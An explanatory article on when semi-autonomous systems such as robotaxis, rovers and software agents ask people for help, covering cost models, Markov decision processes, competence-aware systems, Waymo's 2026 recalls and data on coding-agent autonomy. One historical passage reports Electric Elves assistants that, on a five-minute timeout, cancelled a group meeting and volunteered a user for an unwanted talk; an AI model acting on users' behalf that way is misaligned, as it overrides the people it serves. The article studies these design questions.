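# Appropriate reliance on human assistance: how autonomous systems avoid improper dependence on human operators

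## Semi-autonomous systems and the cost of asking for help

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that completes its tasks alone in some situations and needs a person in others. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot climb stairs and a Mars rover that stops when its wheels meet unexpected resistance and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan. Many self-driving cars are also semi-autonomous, as are software agents that write code or order supplies until they reach a question only their user can answer. Research on appropriate reliance concerns when such a system should turn to a person and when it should carry on alone. Most of this research comes from robotics and automated planning, the branch of AI that computes courses of action in advance.

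*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses a traffic problem as its running example. A car is driving itself with a person in the driver's seat, and a parked truck blocks its lane. To pass, the car has to enter the oncoming lane, but from behind the truck its sensors cannot detect whether another vehicle is coming. It can stop and wait, edge out far enough to see, or pass. It can also involve the person, who might approve the manoeuvre beforehand, watch, ready to take the wheel, or do the driving.

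That person is the human authority, whose approvals, refusals and overrides determine what the system may do alone. An override is a person taking control while the system is acting. For a driverless taxi, the role may fall to an operator, whose job is to assist or supervise one or more machines, often from a distance.

The car can rely on a person too much or too little. Improper reliance means using human help when acting alone, or with less help, would have been better overall. Examples are asking about an empty, clearly visible road, or making the person drive around the truck when a quick "yes" would have been enough. Under-reliance means acting alone when the situation called for help. Reliance here always means a machine's reliance on people.

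### When asking is worth its price

A small calculation captures the basic trade-off. Let p be the chance that the system fails if it acts alone, r the chance that it fails with help, C the cost of a failure and h the cost of the help. Acting alone costs pC on average. Asking costs rC for the failures that still happen, plus h. The system should therefore ask when

(p − r)C > h

The left side is the expected harm that help prevents, and the right side is the burden that help imposes. Suppose a failure does 100 units of harm, help imposes a burden of 2 units, and one attempt in a hundred fails even with help.

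| Chance of failure alone | Expected cost alone | Expected cost with help | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | Ask |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | Act alone |

Asking for help has a cost of 3 in both situations, while not asking has a cost of 2 in one and 5 in the other. If the two situations are equally common, the average cost per encounter is 3 for a car that always asks, 3.5 for one that never asks, and 2.5 for one that chooses the lower-cost option each time.

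The car should ask for help when p exceeds r + h/C, which is 0.03 with these figures. If the cost of a failure is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to 0.012 and the car should ask in both situations. If the cost of help is 5 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 0.06 and the car should ask in neither. Where a person would do no better than the machine, asking is a mistake however small h is.

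The value of r is not always small. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites driving research in which people who had not scanned a curve about five to eight seconds before approaching it failed to slow down enough. A car that hands over control two seconds before an obstacle may therefore get help that is worse than none.

The system must estimate these four numbers itself, which is most of the difficulty. The competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues, for instance, learns from experience how the person is likely to respond.

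### What goes into the cost of help

The single term h combines several costs, which fall on different parties. The most obvious is waiting. When a vehicle needs a remote operator's approval, Basich and colleagues count the time it takes to reach a free operator and then the time until the answer arrives. They separately count the cost to the person, which includes effort, stress, and the other things the person could have been doing. Supervising a left turn and making it by hand take the same time but different amounts of effort. These costs also build up, since people tire after repeated takeovers and may grow frustrated when control keeps passing back and forth.

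A request for help disrupts a person's concentration, in addition to taking time to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that share one human, with penalties for the notification, the answer and every period in which a task stays unfinished. After sending a question, an agent can keep searching old records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person then loses some concentration but spends no time answering.

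When an agent asks a human a question it could have settled itself, it may delay another agent's question that only the human can answer, leaving that agent's task undone. The same happens on the road. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, driverless taxis stood waiting for human confirmation.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent continues with the rest of the task. Two equally unsure agents may therefore be right to make different choices about asking, which a rule based only on uncertainty would not allow.

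### Markov decision processes

The inequality treats asking as one choice at one moment. The car behind the truck faces a string of choices, each of which changes what it can do next. It might wait and find the road clear, or edge forward, see that nothing is coming, and no longer need to ask. The standard tool for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step when outcomes are uncertain. It has four ingredients:

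- **States** are the situations the system distinguishes, such as "behind the truck, view blocked", "edged out, lane clear" and "past the truck".
- **Actions** are what the system can do in each state: stop, edge, go, or ask.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of landing in each possible next state after an action. Edging out might reveal a clear lane seven times in ten and an approaching vehicle the other three.
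- **Costs** attach to taking an action in a state, in whatever unit the designer picks to make lost time, danger and human effort comparable.

A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. It resembles a complete set of standing instructions more than a fixed route, since it covers whatever turn events take. A planning algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. The calculation rests on one relation, where V(s) is the expected cost of everything still to come from state s, a is the action the policy picks there, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′:

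V(s) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

In words, the cost from here on is the cost of this step plus the average cost from wherever the step leads.

In the truck example, with the figures from the table and p = 0.05, going alone costs 5 and asking costs 3. Suppose the car can also wait, at a cost of 1 per minute, and the truck has a one-in-four chance of driving off in any given minute, which would leave the road free. The expected cost of waiting until it leaves is V = 1 + ¾V, so V = 4 and asking is still best. If the truck has an even chance of leaving each minute, then V = 1 + ½V, so V = 2 and the car should wait, whereas the one-shot rule would have it ask the human.

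In the model, asking for help is another action with its own costs and probabilities. In Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, a refusal leaves the car in the same state but still incurs the cost of asking, while an approval lets the manoeuvre go ahead with its usual chances of success. Both of their papers use a variant called the stochastic shortest path problem, in which the system starts in a given state and seeks the lowest-cost way to reach a goal.

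"Markov" means the model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. This assumption fits people poorly. A driver who has taken over six times in an hour is a different helper from a fresh one, but the model can't represent that difference unless the designer includes something like fatigue in the state. Each such addition multiplies the number of states the planner has to handle.

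### Where the idea came from

The subject began with undersea work in the 1970s, when divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and no robot could do a one-off job on the seabed by itself. The practical option was a remotely controlled vehicle with a computer that could take over parts of the work for short stretches. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might divide such work. They proposed a scale, now called levels of automation, that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were arguing against the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale didn't tell designers which level to use, but according to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it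 to.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used decision theory to guide when a program should act, ask the user, or do nothing. It described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with a draft appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if the user did not.

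Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants the action and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.7 if not. Asking then has the highest expected value when the probability that the user wants the action is between about 0.33 and 0.78. Below that range the program should do nothing, and above it the program should act. The limits shift with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program should then require a higher probability before acting. The same comparison of expected values applies to the car, although the uncertainty there is about whether the car can do the job, rather than about what the user wants, as in LookOut.

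LookOut served one user, and if its question went unanswered, it apologised and disappeared. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked in a harder setting, which they describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Systems with adjustable autonomy vary how much they decide for themselves, handing decisions to a person and taking them back. Their Electric Elves project gave members of a research group software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers.

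The first version learned from each user's past answers which decisions to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room with no word from the missing person's Friday. The researchers then made Friday decide alone if it got no answer within five minutes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a rule it had learned.

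The time limit behind these failures ended the waiting, but it forced Friday to decide when it was no better placed to do so than before. Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with planned sequences of steps that can include a delay. Friday might ask the user, push the meeting back by 15 minutes if no answer comes, and only then decide alone. They valued a decision by its expected quality minus a penalty for the time spent waiting, weighted by the chance that the person answers at each moment, and used a Markov decision process to choose among the sequences. The group ran the system for more than six months, and the researchers report that its choices about when to hand over decisions were consistently sensible. Users still wanted more control, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions.

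In 2015, Zilberstein gave a working definition of semi-autonomous systems and distinguished them by whether their planners account for human actions. He argued that many products sold as autonomous are semi-autonomous systems that plan as if no human existed. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, may not take into account that someone could carry it upstairs. A system that includes human actions in its plans could text its owner to ask to be carried to the next floor.

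He also asked whether such a system can cope with a person who is slow to respond. A system reaches a dead end when it can no longer achieve its goal even with human help, as a rover does if it drains its battery and cannot recharge. Zilberstein calls a system strong if it plans with human help in mind and always stays in a safe state until that help comes, assuming only that it comes eventually. A car can wait safely for approval while it is stopped behind the truck, but not once it is halfway into the oncoming lane.

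The label holds only relative to some model of how people behave, and Zilberstein acknowledged that no complete model exists, because people learn, tire, make mistakes and need time to switch from whatever they were doing. He proposed that the planner prioritize avoiding dead ends over minimizing the cost of reaching the goal. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) turned the account into a formal model of a car and its driver, with conditions under which whichever is in control can always act competently.

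## Why designers cannot list every situation in advance

Researchers call a setting an open world if nobody can list all its possible situations before deployment. Roads, offices and homes are open worlds because the possible situations are too numerous, designers leave out things they did not know mattered, and the world changes after testing ends. Designers of systems for these settings therefore cannot decide beforehand, for every situation, whether the system should act alone or ask for help, as they could for a noughts-and-crosses program that only needs to look up the answer.

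### Number, omission and change

Suppose a car describes each situation with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether there are cones in the lane. These features give 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, and each additional feature doubles the total. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was selling about 500,000 trips a week by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. If every trip produced one new combination, the fleet would take about 41 years to encounter them all.

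The number of combinations alone is a smaller problem than it seems, because one rule can cover many of them. "Never drive into flood water" settles half. Testers can also check features two at a time. Thirty features form 435 pairs with four settings each, or 1,740 settings in all. Each test drive covers 435 of these. These tests can still miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a collision in which a Waymo was following a police officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer. A car could pass separate tests on hand signals and blocked views and still fail in that situation.

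A rule can also fail because it leaves something out. Nobody can state all the conditions an action needs to succeed, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and somebody can always think of another requirement.

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that delivers packages on a campus and needs human approval or supervision before it uses a crosswalk. The robot considers only the number of nearby vehicles, while the person who answers may also consider visibility, the time of day and the weather. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a crosswalk with two cars at noon from one with two cars in evening fog, and any fixed rule it follows will treat them the same way,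 even if only one is safe to cross. A system can sometimes identify such a missing feature during deployment from human answers that look inconsistent, but it cannot account for some hazards, such as black ice that its sensors cannot detect.

In his writing on robust AI, Thomas Dietterich distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns. The car stuck behind a parked truck faces a known unknown. Its model includes the possibility of an oncoming vehicle, so the car can estimate the danger and judge that asking for help is worthwhile. An unknown unknown is missing from the model, so the system calculates its chance of failure without it, gets a low number, and continues without asking.

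Training in simulation can leave the same kind of gap. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose work Basich and colleagues summarise, studied agents with "blind spots" in the real world because they were missing or ignoring features that matter there. Their method used human demonstrations to learn where the blind spots were, so that the agent could hand over control when it reached one. It depends on demonstrations that reveal the missing features, which are hard to arrange for situations nobody has thought of.

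Even a complete list would go out of date. Road crews close lanes, and people behave differently around machines as they get used to them. A growing fleet also changes the traffic it drives in. Waymo had about 700 cars in early 2025 and nearly 4,000 by August 2026. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people had gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, its cars blocked intersections and some drivers sat behind them for over three hours. Several Waymos ran out of battery and needed towing. The company accepted that its cars had "contributed to congestion". Tests with a few cars would not have revealed a jam that a large fleet helps to create.

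### Estimating how often something new will appear

Designers cannot list situations they have never seen, but they can estimate the probability that the next situation will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It requires only the number of cases observed so far, N, and the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them, N₁.

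chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

If a car has logged 10,000 cases and 300 kinds appear once each, the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind is 300/10,000, or 3%. The estimate comes from imagining that any one of the logged cases arrived last. That case would have been new only if no other case in the log was of its kind, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 cases.

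A new kind of case may be harmless, so 3% is not a failure rate. The estimate also depends on how finely the designers sort cases. If they separate wet roads from dry ones, some kinds seen twice become two kinds seen once each, and the estimate rises.

The method assumes that every case is drawn independently from the same mix of situations, but a new city or season can change that mix. Suppose the 10,000 cases come from dry months in a desert city, and the company then expands to a rainy city where one case in ten involves standing water. At least 10% of cases there would be new, but the estimate from the log would still be 3%. Another year of desert cases would lower the estimate without making it more accurate for the rainy city.

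Independence also fails when cars from one fleet meet the same event. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos entered a single construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A log would count that closure as a kind of situation seen three times, so it would add nothing to N₁, even though the fleet had met only one such closure. The estimate would then be too low.

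Events that are rare for a single car can be frequent across a fleet. An event that happens to one car once in a hundred years will happen about once a year in a fleet of 100 cars and 40 times a year in a fleet of 4,000. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving cars, says companies can no longer ignore such events once they have about a hundred cars, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

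### What this does to fixed rules

Designers can give a system a fixed list of situations in which it may act alone and have it ask for help in all others, but the list can leave out situations the system could handle alone or include ones it can't. Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that may at first drive unsupervised only on highways, in daylight and in clear weather.

Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters. When it acts alone, it fails 1% of the time in 900 of them and 10% of the time in the other 100. With help, it fails 1% of the time in all of them, and each request for help costs 2 units. The table gives the total expected cost of three lists for two possible costs of a failure.

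| Where the car may act alone | Failure costs 100 | Failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of the 900 easy encounters | 2,400 | 11,400 |
| All 1,000 encounters | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| Exactly the 900 easy encounters | 1,200 | 10,200 |

The short list produces 600 needless requests, and the generous one lets the car act alone in 100 encounters it handles badly. The short list is the worse choice if failures do little harm, but the generous one is far worse if they do serious harm, which is a reason to start cautiously. To match the last row, though, the designers would have to know exactly which encounters are easy.

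Developers usually find out by testing, but Basich and colleagues warn that even cautious developers can overestimate a system's competence from early tests. With a penalty of 100 for failure, the car should ask for help when its chance of failing without it exceeds 3%. A car that fails exactly 3% of the time will still get through 100 attempts without a failure about one time in 20, so testers need roughly 100 failure-free attempts in each kind of situation before they can be fairly confident that the car is below the threshold there. The 300 kinds that appeared once in the log have had one attempt each, and a car that fails one time in ten in such situations will have a perfect record on about 270 of them.

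### Robotaxis in 2026

As Waymo expanded in 2026, its cars encountered many situations they handled badly. Many of the details come from recall reports the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

On 20 April an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which its cars could operate, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo also paused service in San Antonio in late April, after an empty car entered a flooded lane and the water swept it into a creek.

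The new restrictions did not stop another empty Waymo from driving onto a flooded road and getting stuck when storms hit Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), that the flooding had come before any flash flood advisory. It did not answer a question about water from a non-weather source such as a burst main. One passenger said her taxi first got stuck while trying to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot, so even the car's cautious fallback failed. Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. With no driving situations permitted there, the cars stayed off dry streets too.

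Road works caused a longer run of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymos failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

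A passenger who rode through a closed lane that month told The Star that the car swerved through the cones and accelerated to highway speed while police shouted at it to stop. He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway. In June Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also gave its remote staff more ability to help in those zones. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

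*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymos entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. A few days after the company updated its software on 6 November, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto writes that the state also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic, and that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

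Something similar happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after the update.

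Few of these situations would surprise a human driver. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Star that some of what the industry calls edge cases are rare only for autonomous vehicles. Waymo's designers knew that road works, floods and school buses exist, but they could not list every form these take, and a fix for one form often did not cover the next.

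According to Koopman, the cars often do not request help because they do not recognise that they are in trouble. That fits Phoenix, where they missed the signs. In the April flood, however, the car had detected the danger, but its rules still let it continue. None of these reports gives a failure rate, since they leave out the closures and floods that the cars handled properly.

### Broad training instead of a list

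A system does not need an entry for every situation if it can generalise, and much of the industry is counting on this. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told The Star that software developed in one place increasingly works in the next without retraining. He wants the cars to handle edge cases whether or not they have encountered them before, and he cites a record of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also tests its software in AI-generated 3D worlds that include tornadoes, floods and elephants (Hawkins and Preston, 2026, *Google waymo*). General-purpose models go further, because a model that has learned from images and text of every sort has some information about fireworks and burst water mains, even if no engineer wrote a rule about them.

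This is a serious answer to the problem of number, but only a partial answer to omission. A broadly trained system can pick up features that its designers would not have thought to list, and the crash record suggests that the cars cope with many situations that nobody listed. Simulation helps less with omission because a person or a program still has to put each feature into the simulated world. Waymo simulates floods, but they were also among the causes of its 2026 recalls.

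A growing fleet may have more failures in total even if its cars generalise better. A Waymo spokesperson said that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded, which could well be true. But if each car had trouble half as often while the fleet grew from 700 to 4,000 cars, the fleet as a whole would have trouble almost three times as often.

A lower failure rate also does not help the car identify the cases where it is likely to fail. To ask for help at the right moments, it needs an accurate estimate of its chance of failure in the current situation. An estimate that testers have checked in familiar conditions may be badly wrong in new ones. If a system's confidence grows faster than its skill as it becomes more capable, it will ask less often in the cases where it needs help.

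Skill also cannot supply information that the system does not have. The car behind the truck cannot see through it, and a delivery robot cannot deduce which ways of handling a fragile parcel its owner would object to. In such cases the person either knows something the machine does not or has the right to decide. Basich and colleagues see an advantage here in a system that learns its limits without needing to know the reasons for them. A person who knows that a pavement is icy can then hold the robot back, even if the robot has no concept of ice.

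## How a system represents what it can do alone

A person can keep a robot off an icy pavement only if the robot can record that limit and plan around it. The competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues does this with three models. The domain model describes the world and the effects of the system's actions, the autonomy model describes how much the system may do alone, and the feedback model describes how a person is likely to respond. A planner combines all three into one Markov decision process, so the system chooses an action and an amount of human help together.

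### The three models

The domain model for the car behind the parked truck contains the states, actions, transition probabilities and costs of an ordinary planning problem. In one of the researchers' simulations, overtaking an obstruction succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the number of lanes. The designers supply these figures and the system does not revise them. During deployment, it learns how the person behaves.

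The autonomy model starts from a set of levels of autonomy, each of which pairs limits on what the system does alone with the human involvement that makes up for them. The autonomy profile lists the levels that the system may currently use for each action in each situation. For example, a car might be free to wait behind a truck unsupervised but need approval to pass it. The model also gives each level a cost, separate from the cost of the action. This could be the time spent waiting for a remote operator, or the extra energy that a battery-powered robot uses for sharper sensing.

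The feedback model lists the responses a person can give. Its feedback profile is the system's estimate of how likely each response is for each action, situation and level. The model also includes the burden on the person and a prediction of what happens if the person takes over. A driver who grabs the wheel might pass the truck at once or pull back and wait, so the car needs to plan for both.

Basich and colleagues use four levels for the car, with four possible responses: approval, disapproval, override and none.

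| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Hands over the manoeuvre | Drives | None |
| Approval before acting | Proposes the manoeuvre and waits | Says yes or no | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | Carries out the manoeuvre | Watches, ready to take control | Override, none |
| Unsupervised | Carries out the manoeuvre | Can do something else | Override, none |

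The researchers chose such simple signals because a spoken "yes" or a foot on the brake takes little effort and has a clear meaning. However, the signals do not show why the supervisor responded or how strongly, so a light touch on the brake counts the same as an emergency stop. Leaving the controls alone also provides information, because it means the supervisor has allowed the manoeuvre.

The right set of levels can change within a single manoeuvre. In a 2020 simulation of the blocked lane, Basich and colleagues let the car choose between human control and approval while it was in its own lane. Once it entered the oncoming lane, its options were human control and supervision, because it could no longer stop safely to wait for an answer. Their 2022 simulation left out approval because the car had to make a new decision every second or so.

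Other machines need different levels. Basich and colleagues mention a four-level scheme for surgical robots. At the top two levels, the robot operates by itself, but the surgeon still helps select the strategy.

### How the models fit together

In the combined model, a state consists of the situation and the level at which the car last acted. The last level matters because someone who has been supervising the car has a better idea of what it is doing and may be less likely to override it. Designers can also add a small penalty for changing levels, which discourages the car from passing control back and forth. The drawback is that four levels mean four times as many states and four times as many choices in each, so the planner may have 16 times as many combinations to weigh.

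The combined transition function gives the probability that the car ends up in situation s′ after choosing action a in situation s. T stands for the outcomes when the car acts, H for the outcomes when a person takes control, and T₂ for the outcomes when the car acts under supervision.

Human control: H(s, a, s′)

Approval before acting: P(approval) × T₂(s, a, s′) + P(disapproval) × [s = s′]

Supervised or unsupervised: P(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + P(override) × H(s, a, s′)

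Under human control, the outcome depends only on what the person does. When the car asks for approval and the person agrees, it attempts the manoeuvre under supervision, so the person can still step in. If the person refuses, the car stays where it was. The square brackets express this by equalling 1 if s and s′ are the same situation and 0 otherwise. When the car acts without asking, it gets its own usual outcomes if nobody overrides it and the person's outcomes if somebody does.

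Basich and colleagues expect overrides to be rarer, or impossible, when nobody is supervising. Their 2020 version of the function had a separate line for unsupervised action, with no overrides, and it let the car carry out an approved action without supervision.

Suppose the car's attempts to pass the truck succeed 80% of the time and otherwise leave it behind the truck, while a person who takes over always gets past. The person objects to 30% of attempts, either by refusing beforehand or by overriding the car during the manoeuvre, but never overrides an attempt after approving it. Nobody overrides the unsupervised car. One attempt then gets the car past the truck with the following probabilities.

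| Level | Calculation | Chance of getting past |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 1 | 1.00 |
| Approval before acting | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Supervised | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.86 |
| Unsupervised | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Supervision does better than acting alone because the person finishes the manoeuvres they interrupt. The figure of 0.86 is probably too low, because the function assumes that the person overrides attempts that would have worked as often as attempts that would have failed. If a supervisor stepped in whenever an attempt was about to fail, the car would always get past.

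The model can also describe a car that can never reach its goal, which happens if approval is the only level of autonomy and the person refuses every request. Basich and colleagues avoid this by including a level, such as human control, at which a person can always finish the task, though this may carry a large penalty in the model.

The three models each supply one penalty, for the action, the level and the effort required of the person. The designer decides how to combine these penalties, and the simplest way is a weighted sum. If the person's effort had a low weight, the car would ask its owner for help with anything slightly difficult for it.

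### Limits on autonomy

Some limits in the autonomy profile are permanent. A legal limit might forbid the car to drive itself in a school zone, and a technical one might forbid it in snow that interferes with its sensors. In the researchers' example of an ethical limit, the car may not hand control to a driver who is drowsy or otherwise unfit to drive.

Limits that are sensible on their own can conflict. For example, a car may not be allowed to drive itself in a snowstorm or to hand control to a drowsy driver. Its designers need to make sure that it can still stop somewhere safe when both limits apply.

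A system's tentative limits can change with experience. A car might at first need approval for every move without a clear view of the road. If the person turns out to accept the risk of edging forward, the car may later do that unsupervised but still ask before passing a truck.

Designers do not have to put every limit in the profile. If the driver always overrode the car in school zones, the car would never drive itself through one, even without a rule against it. But then the driver would have to enforce the law every time. Basich and colleagues see a trade-off between the designers' work and the driver's.

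### Competence as the cheapest level

The system's competence for an action in a situation is the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost, given how the person really responds.

competence(s, a) = the level l that minimises Q(s, a, l)

Q(s, a, l) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s at level l and then following the best plan from the resulting state. Calculating it exactly requires the person's true response probabilities. The system has only the estimates in its feedback profile, which it improves with experience, so it can be wrong about its own competence.

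Researchers who study classifiers usually treat competence as a score, such as the share of cases a program gets right. Basich and colleagues based their idea of competence on definitions for human workers. A competent employee knows when to go ahead, when to ask for help and what kind to ask for, but may not be able to do everything alone.

The costs in their navigation simulation show how the comparison works. It costs the person 10 units to drive, 2 to answer a request for approval and 1 to supervise. The system pays another 3 if the person refuses and another 10 if the person overrides. Let p be the probability that the person objects, and assume for now that it is the same for refusals and overrides. The expected costs are then:

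- human control: 10
- approval before acting: 2 + 3p
- supervised: 1 + 10p

Supervision has a lower expected penalty than asking first when 1 + 10p is less than 2 + 3p, or when p, the chance that the person objects, is below 1/7 (about 14%). It has a lower expected penalty than human control when p is below 0.9. A person who rarely objects should therefore watch, since occasional overrides add up to a smaller penalty than a question every time.

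This calculation is misleading because it leaves out what happens after a refusal. It implies that human control is never the best level, since the cost of asking is at most 5 even if the person always refuses. After an override the person completes the manoeuvre, but after a refusal the car is still behind the truck and has to do something else. If the person then has to drive, a refusal adds another 10 units and the expected cost of asking becomes 2 + 13p.

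| Chance of objection | Supervised | Approval, ignoring what follows a refusal | Approval, with the person driving after a refusal | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.15 | 2.65 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 4.85 | 14.35 | 10 |

When the penalty for driving is included, asking first is never the best choice. Supervision is best below 90% and human control is best above it. If the next step after a refusal has a penalty of w, the penalty for asking is 2 + (3 + w)p. Asking can be better than supervision only if w is below 6, however likely the person is to object. Asking for permission is therefore most useful when the car has a low-penalty alternative, such as a short wait or another road.

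The assumption that p is the same for refusals and overrides is also doubtful. A cautious driver might refuse 40% of requests but override only 5% of the same manoeuvres while watching them. Asking would then have a cost of 3.2, even ignoring what follows a refusal, compared with 1.5 for supervision. In the 2022 model, an approved manoeuvre still goes ahead under supervision, so the person may override it, which further raises the cost of asking.

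The comparison omits unsupervised driving because it would always have the lowest cost. The simulation assigns no cost to the person for this mode, and nobody overrides the car, so the cost is zero at every value of p, whether the car is at a crowded junction or on an empty road. At junctions and obstructions, the autonomy profile keeps the car from choosing unsupervised driving until the person agrees to it.

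The formal definition of competence compares the costs of every level, including those the person would never allow, so it doesn't by itself capture the person's refusal. In their simulations, Basich and colleagues count the car's competence as human control wherever the simulated person would object, and as unsupervised driving everywhere else. Approval and supervision are never the best level for a car that knows the person's responses perfectly. The simulated people follow fixed rules apart from some random errors, so such a car would gain little from asking or being watched.

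Including a penalty for failure would also make unsupervised driving less attractive. Suppose an accident carries a penalty of 1,000 units, a supervisor would prevent every accident, and the person overrides 2% of manoeuvres. Supervision then has an expected penalty of 1.2 units. Unsupervised driving has a lower expected penalty only if the car has an accident in fewer than 0.12% of attempts, or about one in 830.

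### How the person affects the machine's competence

Suppose two people own identical cars, and each car may cross a certain junction under either supervision or human control. One owner overrides the car in 5% of crossings and the other in 95%. The penalty for supervised driving is 1.5 with the first owner and 10.5 with the second. The first car's competence at the junction is therefore supervised driving, and the second car's is human control, although both cars run the same software.

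Competence in this sense depends on both the person and the machine. Basich and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". Distrust can also make the highest permitted level of autonomy a poor choice. If someone allows the car to drive unsupervised but keeps grabbing the wheel, the interruptions may be more burdensome than supervision would be.

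Basich and colleagues defend the definition partly because it derives the cut-off from the costs instead of using an arbitrary performance threshold. If a car counted as competent when it succeeded 99% of the time, somebody would have to justify the 99%, and the same figure would apply whether a failure meant a short delay or a crash. In the navigation example, their definition puts the cut-off between supervision and human control at 90%, and it would drop to 40% if human control had a cost of 5 instead of 10.

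The designer still has to make a judgement, but about costs instead of a success rate. Costs are easier to argue about because people can measure waiting time and compare kinds of effort. The simulations still used thresholds for the simulated person, who agreed to unsupervised driving once the probability of an override fell below 15% for navigation or 5% for passing an obstacle.

The definition also includes risks that only the person knows about. A driver who has seen a forecast of ice would lower the car's competence for the day, even though its score from tests on dry roads would not change.

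Data from AI agents partly support the objection that these measures capture permission rather than skill. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its user. By default, the user has to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Many people seem to move from approving each action to supervising the program as they gain experience, whether or not the software has changed. Some may have disliked the default from the start and taken a while to change it.

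Anthropic also found that the program's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. The company concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle.

A system's skill is still related to how much people permit it to do. Among Anthropic's staff, the program's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who watch a system work can adjust their trust to match its ability.

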